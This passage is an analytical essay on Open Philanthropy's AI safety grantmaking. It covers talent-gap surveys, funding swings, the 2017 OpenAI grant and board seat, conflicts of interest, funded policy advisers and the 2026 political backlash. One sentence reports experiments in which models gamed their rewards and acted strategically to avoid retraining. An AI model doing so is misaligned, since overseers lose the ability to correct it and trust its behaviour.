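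These sums are far above normal salaries, and they became a popular argument for working at such organisations instead of donating to them. The sums are weak evidence about AI safety, though. The 2018 sample included four people from Open Philanthropy but only one each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. For senior staff, a tenth of the answers were $380,000 or less and a tenth were $20 million or more. 80,000 Hours warned that people had answered quickly and that the previous year's results might have influenced their answers.

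Asking how much money an organisation would take to give up an employee has a deeper fault, because the answer also depends on how much the organisation values extra money. Suppose each extra dollar would do only a tenth as much good as the organisation's ordinary spending. It would then ask for $3 million to give up an employee who does as much good as $300,000 of ordinary spending. A huge figure can therefore mean that the employee is exceptionally valuable or that the organisation has little use for more money.

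One question in 2018 was closer to Open Philanthropy's problem, asking how much it should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, but respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would go to effective altruism and long-term causes that year, and others that it would go to health grants decades later.

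The 2017 survey also asked leaders how much more good they could do with twice the funding or with twice as many suitable applicants, which did not require them to put a monetary value on a person. The 18 who answered estimated, on average, 36% more with the funding and 48% more with the applicants. By this measure, people were somewhat scarcer than money, but money was still very useful.

### The retreat from the "talent gap"

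Many readers noticed that the organisations that put such high values on staff were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the 2018 results, *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience*, called this the "EA talent paradox".

80,000 Hours offered an explanation in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*. The survey had measured the financial value of people the organisations had already found, trained and learned to trust. Finding a new recruit takes senior staff time, and the recruit may turn out badly. A team of fewer than 30 people can also absorb only a few newcomers each year, so it gains a lot from hiring the best possible candidate for each place and has to reject many good ones.

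Commenters replied that these organisations lacked the capacity to use more people, and that calling this a talent shortage was misleading. They had a good point, because a campaign to attract more applicants does little for a group that cannot supervise them, and it may harm the applicants. One commenter worried that a 23-year-old might leave a promising career because organisations say they need good people, then spend years applying to them without success.

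In April 2019, 80,000 Hours stopped referring to talent shortages in general and wrote that fields lack particular skills. It said a "talent gap" may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute. In AI safety, the scarce people included machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood the long-term risks, managers able to run a small nonprofit, and policy experts who could get influential government jobs. It also wrote that an organisation might be short of both money and people, or of neither.

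The new account was more accurate, and 80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing it, since a careers adviser benefits when people believe that careers matter more than donations. It also included a cause of the shortage that Todd's essay had not emphasized. From 2014, large new funders, especially Open Philanthropy, entered 80,000 Hours' priority fields, and demand for certain skills rose faster than the number of people who had them. A big funder that enters a small field should therefore expect to run out of people to fund, even if money was the main problem before it arrived.

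Later survey questions gave lower figures. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 leaders, mostly focused on building the effective altruism movement, to imagine a normal hiring round. The averages below show how much their answers depended on what they were asked to give up.

| What the money had to make up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: a recent employee doing no work for anyone for three years | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
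| 2024: leaving the post empty | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024: hiring the second choice instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 |

On the 2024 figures, an organisation that loses its first choice keeps about two-thirds of the value of the post by hiring the runner-up. The last row is therefore the best guide for a strong applicant wondering what difference taking the job would make. A funder considering whether to pay for recruitment needs a different figure, because someone new to the field may later take other posts. The same leaders valued gaining a person with the lifetime potential of a typical hire at an average of about $2 million for a junior employee and $7.3 million for a senior one. Several respondents found these questions very hard to understand, so budgets should not rely heavily on any of the figures.

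The leaders also estimated how much more money their organisations could use in a year before an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it did then. The total was $86 million. Leaders who valued good staff highly could evidently still use more money.

A funder looking at another cause would do better to ask each organisation more concrete questions, such as whom it would hire next, whether that person would accept, who would supervise them, and how it would use the money if they refused. An organisation with a candidate but no money for a salary needs a grant. If it has the money but no candidate, the funder should look at training. If nobody could supervise the new hire, the funder should look at the supply of managers.

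### Surplus, shortage and surplus again

In a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes, which include global health and animal welfare as well as AI. The movement had about 7,400 active members. The committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and in recent years it had grown considerably faster than the membership.

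Todd roughly estimated that employing 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each would have cost $75 million in 2015, when the committed money could have provided $200 million a year indefinitely. By 2021 the wages would have been $225 million and the income $1 billion, so the annual surplus had grown from $125 million to $775 million. The calculation counts only members' wages. Todd acknowledged that donors could also employ outsiders, such as academics, and a field that does this can use much more money.

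He thought the scarcest people were those who could make large spending possible: researchers with ideas for big projects, managers able to run them, and grantmakers able to judge them. He would typically have needed more than $3 million a year in donations, and often more than $10 million, to give up one good person of this kind. But he also counted only about 240 suitable job openings a year, mostly in supporting roles, for perhaps 1,000 members early in their careers, so jobs were scarce for many of them.

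Much of the surplus was unrealised wealth, and a large part of it belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned that the company could easily lose 80% of its value. It collapsed in November 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023), which relied largely on anecdotes and forum posts, reported that by autumn 2023 several funders had more good applications than money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, expected to be short by $450,000 a month. Two new grant programmes received about 600 and 500 applications and had little money to give.

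As in 2015, the number of applications did not show how many deserved support, which Skoglund and Jona acknowledged. They also found that the AI teams at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, had enough money but too few people to assess all the plausible grants. Cotra was the only grantmaker there working mainly on technical safety. A researcher whom a small fund rejected in 2023 would have blamed a shortage of money, even though the largest donor was short of staff instead.

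Open Philanthropy could deal with a shortage of staff by hiring, and its global catastrophic risks team was recruiting for 16 roles. It could also let people who had time to read applications choose the grants, as it did when it offered to match donations to the Long-Term Future Fund up to $3.5 million. But matching makes a large donor's gift depend on how much smaller donors give, so it works less well when the smaller donors have just lost money.

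By 2026 money was plentiful again, at least at Open Philanthropy, which expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Interest in the research had also grown. In 2015 Todd had worried that few people wanted to do it, but in late 2025 the main difficulty was finding people to supervise those who did. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. It concluded that a lack of senior researchers to mentor juniors was making organisations extremely selective and keeping promising candidates out. It also found that AI was making this worse, because automation raises the standard human researchers have to meet.

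The shortage of mentors is hard for a funder to fix because the people who could train more of them are already scarce. Funding more beginners' courses would increase the number of people waiting for a mentor. Paying experienced researchers to supervise for part of each week would reduce that number, but leave them less time for their own research.

Grantmakers are scarce for a similar reason. A post of May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that more grantmakers could also find more people to start new organisations, who were also scarce. The blogger Scott Alexander asked in reply why charities could not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such work. When he had asked this before, he was told that the job needed relatively senior people focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience.

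Anyone with six years' experience in the field in 2026 had started by 2020, when the field was much smaller, so higher salaries can do little to increase their number quickly. A funder that requires that much experience will have to wait, or recruit experienced people from other fields and teach them about AI. The post reports some success with recruiting from other fields in the search for founders, several of whom came from outside the grantmakers' networks.

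## Foreseeing how the funding could do harm

A failed grant usually just wastes money, but some grants leave the world worse off. This is a real danger in AI, where much of the work is warning people that something terrible may be coming. In its 2015 and 2016 posts, Open Philanthropy named five ways this could go wrong, but said little about the harm that might come from funding a company that builds AI. Ten months after the main post, it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

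### The harms named in advance

Karnofsky worried that publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated news coverage, which could bring on premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed the regulation could then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He also worried that grantees could make the whole subject look foolish by producing research that leading scientists thought poor, and that those paid to study misuse would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible.

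He described safeguards but no warning signs. The signs in this table are ones that a funder could have tracked from the start.

| Harm | Early sign | Safeguard planned in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated media coverage | Stories that leave out AI's benefits or the uncertainty | A communications strategy that kept the benefits in view |
| Premature regulation | Bills that restrict ordinary AI because of distant dangers | Independent analysis of whether to regulate, even if the answer was no |
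| Hostile researchers | Leading researchers refusing to meet or to review proposals | Close contact with them |
| Weak research | Experts dismissing funded papers, good students avoiding the subject | Technical experts to judge proposals |
| Misuse grantees seeking attention | Reports that always find the danger growing | Caution about making such grants |

### Publicity and public alarm

Karnofsky believed that attempts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate coverage by 2016. He hoped to interest people in reducing the risks without leading them to see AI as "more threatening than positive". Open Philanthropy has since relaxed this restraint. By 2025, the work Berger and Oehlsen found valuable included building broad public awareness of AI's risks and producing good journalism about where AI was heading. The change makes sense if the danger is now closer, but it gives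 critics more reason to hold safety funders partly responsible for public alarm.

Many people are alarmed about AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll can't show where people got the idea, or that they are exaggerating, since experts disagree about how large the risk is. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a global priority, and they reach far more people than most grantees do.

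The coverage of Jacob Coxon comes closer to what Karnofsky feared. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and more than a hundred million people read his post within a day. The press described a programmer who had re-examined his own work and was horrified. But the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had held these fears before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that an effective altruist network with a practised media strategy helped him choose when to go public. If Goertzel is right, the popular account misled people about Coxon's past. Still, Goertzel accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt, and a warning can be true even if it is skilfully publicised.

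### Whether research would prevent bad regulation

In 2016 Karnofsky had the impression that regulating AI then would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview had also called it premature to advocate regulation, because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well. Karnofsky thought AI risk had already received enough attention, some of it exaggerated, that governments might act too soon even if Open Philanthropy stayed out of the field.

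The overview guessed that funding the field would make bad regulation less likely on balance, for three reasons:

- Careful study of the policy options would make regulation more likely only if it turned out to be needed.
- Governments might regulate AI eventually anyway, and earlier study would help them do it well.
- Technical research was especially unlikely to increase regulation, because people would see less need for it if computer scientists seemed to be paying attention to the risks.

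Some simple arithmetic shows what the argument needs:

> chance of bad regulation = chance of regulation × chance that it is bad if it happens

Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 20% chance of regulating, and a 60% chance of doing it badly if they do. The chance of bad regulation is then 12%. If policy research halves the 60% to 30%, the chance of bad regulation falls to 6%, as long as regulation becomes no more likely. But if the research also makes governments twice as likely to regulate, the chance of bad regulation returns to 12%. The funder may still be pleased, because the chance of good regulation has risen from 8% to 28%, but the research has not reduced the harm the funder was worried about.

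Governments did not regulate advanced AI prematurely in the early years. The White House concluded in 2016 that long-term fears should have little effect on policy, and the main laws on advanced AI took effect only after ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy deserves little credit for this, since American officials already showed little interest in regulating before it had made most of its grants.

Open Philanthropy's own view of regulation changed slowly. In a 2020 post that Berger and Oehlsen quote, Muehlhauser still did not know whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought there were many measures governments "can and should use right now", though they were usually sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

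A critic could say that the regulation Open Philanthropy feared in 2016 had come, and that the organization had joined the people it once warned against. A supporter could reply that regulation was no longer premature. Karnofsky could have made this dispute easier to settle by naming in advance a capability or accident that would justify regulation.

The fear that research would move abroad persists. Forlini reports that the Trump administration opposes regulation partly because it might help China gain on the United States. So far there is little sign that research is leaving. California's SB 53 requires large developers to adopt certain safety practices, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. But SB 53 is fairly light, and companies might respond differently to a strict law.

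The overview's reason about technical research now looks the weakest of the three. Eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell turned to work on safety, and demand for regulation grew. Research reassures people only if it finds that a problem is manageable. Berger and Oehlsen describe experiments in which models gamed their rewards and behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Results like these rightly strengthen the case for regulation, so a funder can't promise companies or politicians that technical research will prevent it.

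### Researchers, reviewers and attention

Open Philanthropy planned to rely on experts to avoid funding weak research. Karnofsky wrote that it would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's grant round if its own non-technical staff had been choosing the winners. He also recognized that this safeguard was difficult to use because leading researchers are extremely busy and seldom have time to give thorough advice.

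Relations with researchers went better than he had feared. In 2017 Dewey described a workshop at which academics "quickly jumped on board" with the problems Open Philanthropy cared about, and mentioned a large grant to Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal. We can't be confident that the grant led to Bengio's later turn to safety, because rapid progress in AI gave him another good reason. Some researchers, including Goertzel, are still hostile, but the field as a whole did not refuse to discuss the risks. The success of training with human feedback also made it harder to dismiss safety research as unserious.

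When making academic grants, Dewey preferred to spend a lot of time with professors and students working out which projects would be most useful, because he thought Open Philanthropy's interests were slightly unusual and hard to explain. This prevents misunderstandings, but it also gives the funder considerable influence over what academics study. If the funder has misjudged the problem, the academics will share its mistake.

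The RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute, is a small test of the worry about misuse grantees. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risks and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to *Politico* figures repeated in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). RAND produced one of the two conflicting studies of biological attacks that Berger and Oehlsen describe. Its study found that the language models of the time did not substantially raise the risk, while the other group found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. An institute that wanted only attention would have had little reason to publish the reassuring result. Grantees may still have an incentive to raise alarm, though, if journalists give alarming studies more space.

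### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a proposal of its own. Open Philanthropy (2017) set out the terms in March. It would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as OpenAI liked, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Each year's payment was larger than Farquhar's estimate of what the AI safety field spent in 2016.

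The case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably influence events far more than any group that studied only the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also expected that if a leading laboratory took up safety research, the subject would gain legitimacy and the people working on it would have better careers.

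When OpenAI started, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought could turn out to be helpful or dangerous. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, and it expected their different starting assumptions to lead to useful discussions.

In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy never discusses whether the money might speed up AI development or intensify competition between laboratories, although it says that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. Karnofsky had named racing as a cause of accidents only ten months earlier. This is the most serious gap in the reasoning, because the possible harm followed directly from OpenAI's everyday work.

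Even a very small harm could have cancelled the benefit. Suppose OpenAI accounts for a fifth of all accident risk from AI, and a new director has a 5% chance of bringing about a change that removes a tenth of OpenAI's share. The expected benefit is a 0.1% cut in total risk (20% × 5% × 10%). If the grant also raised total risk by 0.1% by worsening the race, it would have had no net benefit. These numbers are invented, but nobody could measure effects this small, so any conclusion about whether the grant did good or harm depends on judgement.

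### Objections and replies

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published in April 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that the grant was a mistake however OpenAI's research turned out. If the research was leading towards superintelligence, he thought OpenAI was taking away DeepMind's comfortable lead, and with it the time to check for dangerous mistakes. OpenAI would also help less careful groups by publishing its results. If the research was leading nowhere near superintelligence, he thought OpenAI would draw money, recruits and attention away from places such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly, and would take up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

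Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, so DeepMind had never been alone. Another, Andrew Schreiber, thought DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more to start a race than OpenAI had by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, especially in Asia, where the game matters so much. A third expected people to take safety more seriously if a laboratory that did excellent research talked about it. These replies weaken the claim that OpenAI caused the race, but they don't show that giving it more money was harmless.

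In his other essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the $30 million grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI. He reasoned that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted the public support of a leading safety funder instead. If the money did matter, then in his view the grant was expanding a laboratory that made the world less safe.

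Readers objected that OpenAI was already famous and well funded and did not need an endorsement, and that pledges are not the same as money received. OpenAI may also simply have wanted Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman's argument about the effect on newcomers was stronger. He predicted that people deciding where to give or work a year later would see OpenAI on the same list as the safety groups and assume that experts agreed it deserved resources.

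A later defence of the grant is that OpenAI would almost certainly have existed without it, because other donors had already committed money. With less cash, OpenAI might have gone to investors sooner and set up its profit-making arm before 2019, in which case the grant delayed commercial pressure a little. The reply is that AI research is unpredictable, and extra money pays for extra attempts at a breakthrough. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For a laboratory that already has $100 million, it raises the chance from 63% to 73%. The grant would therefore have done less harm if OpenAI could collect more of its other pledges.

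### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her place on the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out against the wishes of employees and investors. A funder that pays for a board seat should find out how much the board can do in practice.

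Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership had made concrete changes to what OpenAI did or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking. These were the right questions, but outsiders still have no detailed answer. The grant's defenders say that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that there are legal limits on what anyone can disclose. That may well be true, but outsiders still find the benefits as hard to check as the harms.

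Some of the people at OpenAI who cared most about safety left to found Anthropic, which became another strong competitor. They might have done so without the grant. Still, anyone who supports safety-minded researchers inside a leading laboratory should expect some of them to eventually start a rival.

### Personal ties and the influence of one funder

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also relied largely on its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading candidates.

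The ties do not show that the decision was corrupt or wrong. The field was so small that it was hard to find anyone who knew the subject and had no connection to the people in it, and Open Philanthropy did talk to several other organisations before it decided. But when readers learn of a conflict, all they can do is trust the decision less. Open Philanthropy would have done better to ask someone with no ties to OpenAI to write the strongest case against the grant, and to publish it. Instead, in August 2017 it stopped publishing such relationships by default.

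Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. A donor who owns part of an AI company and also funds people who study, advise or criticise that company may act entirely in good faith, but the public still has reason to ask which interest comes first.

A dominant funder can also do harm through the grants it doesn't make. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, believes the main donor's concern for public relations has stifled Open Philanthropy, according to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025). This is one critic's opinion, but if he is right, the loss would be almost invisible, because it consists of projects that nobody started for fear of embarrassing the donor.

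### The fight over funded advisers

In October 2023 *Politico* published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many of them had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. The article suggested that the network might crowd out other worries about AI and benefit leading companies with ties to it. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert and repeated critics' fear that long-term risks would distract Congress.

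Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the critique of *Concrete Problems* with Dobbe, explained how the companies might benefit. If developers needed a licence, she said in remarks reprinted by The New American, a conservative magazine, only "a subset of companies" would be able to meet the conditions, and existing monopolies would grow stronger. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms. The measures that Berger and Oehlsen praise, including SB 53, apply to large developers.

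Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in choosing, training or placing fellows. This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy directed particular people. But a funder can still affect the range of views in Washington through its choice of which fellowship to support, even if it has no say in who the fellows are.

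Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports his criticism. It also reports that Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House order on AI. Matheny may have overstated this, since leaders like to tell their staff that their work matters. If he did not, an institute that Open Philanthropy funded influenced government policy within months of the grants.

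That influence may have been good for the country, since officials needed advice about AI and few people in government could supply it. The objection is about who chose the advisers, and Open Philanthropy could have partly answered it early on by publishing a list of every funded adviser and the subjects each worked on.

### From criticism to a political campaign

The dispute became more partisan in 2025. That October David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. In September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the attacks widened to effective altruism as a whole. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that President Trump called the danger from AI a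 hoax. Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted rules tough enough to damage American competitiveness.

In 2017 Hoffman attacked the OpenAI grant for helping to speed up AI. Scribner mentions the same grant as an example of the movement's money, and by 2026 the movement was accused of trying to slow AI down.

Other accusations concerned hidden coordination. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, claimed that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn the public about AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged that political committees, charities, research groups and advocates had planned together to win support for a government-imposed slowdown.

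People who share a belief often fund one another and work together, so common donors are weak evidence of a plot and no evidence that the belief is wrong. But if one donor supports five groups, a reader who takes their warnings as five independent opinions will be misled, so the critics are right to ask for disclosure, whatever their motives.

Some of those motives are commercial too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the backlash because they want AI left unregulated, though he agrees that well-funded groups warning about AI also deserve scepticism. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include Anthropic,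 which favours more regulation than some of the others, so the total does not measure spending against safety rules. AI companies' lobbying also rose sharply in the third quarter of the year, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

Berger and Oehlsen had wanted to keep AI safety bipartisan, and they called attempts to give it a party label a mistake. But effective altruism was an easy target, since about 70% of the effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left. The issue still has not split neatly along party lines. In July 2026, members of both parties backed a House bill that would require audits and transparency reports from leading AI developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Two weeks after the September attacks, the same administration agreed to voluntary safety commitments with AI companies. So far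 the backlash seems to have damaged effective altruism's reputation more than it has damaged support for safety measures.

### What a funder could have watched for

Several of these harms had warning signs early enough for a funder to act. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, while the three-year grant was still running. If Open Philanthropy had written down in 2017 that it would conduct a full review before the next payment if OpenAI changed its legal structure, it would have had a reason to stop and a little leverage over the terms. It could also have tracked how many of OpenAI's staff worked on safety and whether the board had ever delayed a release. Instead, it planned an informal review each year and a deeper one only at the end.

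For policy work, a funder could count how often its grantees advise against regulation and how many of them rely on its grants for most of their income. It could also check whether offices of both parties accept its fellows. If grantees always recommend more rules, or one party stops taking fellows, the funder should find out why before the press reports it.

Harms that leave records, such as personal ties and salaries paid to government advisers, are fairly easy to trace to Open Philanthropy. Public alarm is much harder to trace, because films, company leaders and the AI systems themselves all contributed to it. The backlash also had many causes, including company money and an administration that wanted faster AI development.

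The grant's effect on the speed of AI development is the hardest to trace. Nobody can know what would have happened after 2017 without the grant, and its $30 million was soon tiny compared with what investors gave OpenAI. Yet even a slight acceleration could matter more than all the other harms in this section combined. A funder has to assess that risk before making a grant, because a later review is unlikely to detect the effect.

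## Consulting people who might disagree

A funder that may never be able to detect its mistakes afterwards needs critics to find them first. In the couple of months before 6 May 2016, Karnofsky and his colleagues sought critics among AI researchers they did not already know well. They asked 35 people for a conversation and had spoken to 25 when he published. About three-quarters of these were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were students or junior researchers at leading departments and laboratories.

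### What 25 conversations could show

The conversations made Open Philanthropy slightly more positive about the cause. Karnofsky had expected to meet many dismissive researchers but met only a couple who were highly sceptical. Most people he and his colleagues spoke to had not thought much about the risks. Those who had views mostly seemed to support his, though he warned that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written.

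A few well-known researchers whom he thought likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk. If two of the 25 people he reached were strong sceptics, their share was 8%. If all ten people he did not reach were strong sceptics too, the share would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. The true share was probably lower than 34%, since some of the ten may just have been busy, but the outreach was partly meant to find sceptics and it missed some of the most likely ones.

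Other people may have kept their doubts to themselves out of politeness. An academic has little to gain from telling a possible funder that its new programme is a bad idea. If ten of the 25 had serious doubts and six of them kept quiet, Karnofsky would have counted only four doubters. Because the conversations were confidential, colleagues could not judge people for what they said, but the funder still could, and outsiders could not check Karnofsky's summary. Open Philanthropy had published notes from some of its 2014 conversations with computer scientists.

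The conversations were a better test of whether Open Philanthropy had missed a well-known refutation. If one researcher in ten knew of a decisive objection, 25 randomly chosen researchers would have a 93% chance of including at least one who knew it. But many conversations were short, and the people most likely to have a worked-out objection may have declined to take part.

Karnofsky was also already inclined to prioritize AI risk. According to *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he guessed in June 2014 that researchers were neglecting the problem without good reason, and he hoped to make it a priority if he turned out to be right.

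### Friends as technical advisers

Karnofsky relied much more on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He considered all three to be at the cutting edge of AI research, but acknowledged that they were fairly junior and not representative of the field.

They could give Karnofsky far more time than a stranger would. Over several months they wrote a document on the "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. They met three other early-career researchers at Open Philanthropy's offices, and the six continued the work together. Their estimates were an important reason for Karnofsky's view of how soon transformative AI might arrive.

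Six people who work on a question together do not provide six independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, for example, the average of all six estimates is only as accurate as the average of 1.5 independent ones. Ideally, Karnofsky would have consulted leading researchers from many parts of the field, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. He doubted that such people would give the time, and thought arranging it might take years even if they did.

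The document was not public when he wrote. He admitted outsiders could reach his view of the open problems only by becoming experts or by building their own trusting relationships with experts. He was honest about this, but a sceptical reader still had no way to find an error in one of the most important parts of the argument.

### The echo chamber

One of Karnofsky's reservations was the risk that Open Philanthropy's thinking was "distorted by being in an 'echo chamber'", with his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his opinion of the cause. He did not consider this fatal. A month earlier, in *Hits-based giving*, he had argued that a funder looking for important ideas that most people reject will get the most help from people who already accept them, some of whom will be friends. Refusing to listen to friends might therefore make the funder miss one of the rare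 big successes that hits-based giving depends on.

As safeguards, he proposed that staff tell decision-makers about personal ties, look for the best counter-arguments and ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement. Senior staff would try to understand the main issues themselves and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

In AI, it was hard to find colleagues without ties to people already concerned about the risks. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Beckstead came from the Future of Humanity Institute and shared a house with Karnofsky. Connections like Dewey's did put Open Philanthropy in touch with the people who had thought most about the risks, which Karnofsky presented as an advantage, but nearly all those people had reached the same conclusion.

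The defence in *Hits-based giving* applies equally well to a group that is right before everyone else and a group that has made a shared mistake. Karnofsky did say it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with him, but that is a weak test, and Stuart Russell's support was enough to pass it.

In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. He also said he would now give less weight to a lack of expert endorsement and more weight to arguments that interested effective altruists. Both changes make it harder for critics outside the network to correct him.

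Later critics have mostly attacked the network's influence rather than the 2016 consultation. *Politico* objected to the network's advisers in Washington, and Hoffman feared that newcomers would mistake the OpenAI grant for expert agreement. The ties have also become closer. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since hired Karnofsky, according to a *Fortune* report cited in the wiki biography *Holden Karnofsky*. The 2016 advice could still be right, but an independent check on it has to come from people outside the network.

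### The search for counter-arguments

Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview described "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. Staff contacted senior computer scientists and read a discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. They considered the discussion broadly representative of the opposing case and found it largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many critics had argued against the danger of conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the claim was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

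The complaint was fair, but comments on a website are unlikely to contain the strongest version of an objection. For a fuller treatment, the overview recommended a collection of objections and replies, but it was written by Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI.

The overview also drew a questionable inference from an open letter on AI research priorities that many leading researchers signed in 2015. If they meant to support research on losing control of AI, it argued, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they signed without thinking about it, that was also worrying, because the people best placed to examine the problem were not doing so. This reasoning is sound only if some other response, such as signing with a public disclaimer, would have counted against the cause.

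Karnofsky had most closely examined an objection of his own. In 2012 he argued that people might build powerful AI as a tool, which gives its users information, rather than as an agent, which acts on its own. He guessed that this was the unspoken reason experts ignored MIRI. He later gave the idea less weight, partly because progress in reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than tools, which was a good reason. He was also influenced by seeing no AI researchers make the argument in response to *Superintelligence*, but this is weaker evidence because he had concluded that most of them had not thought about the subject.

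### Etzioni's objections and the replies

At least one prominent researcher, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was making a similar argument. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a machine can be extremely good at solving problems without having a will of its own.

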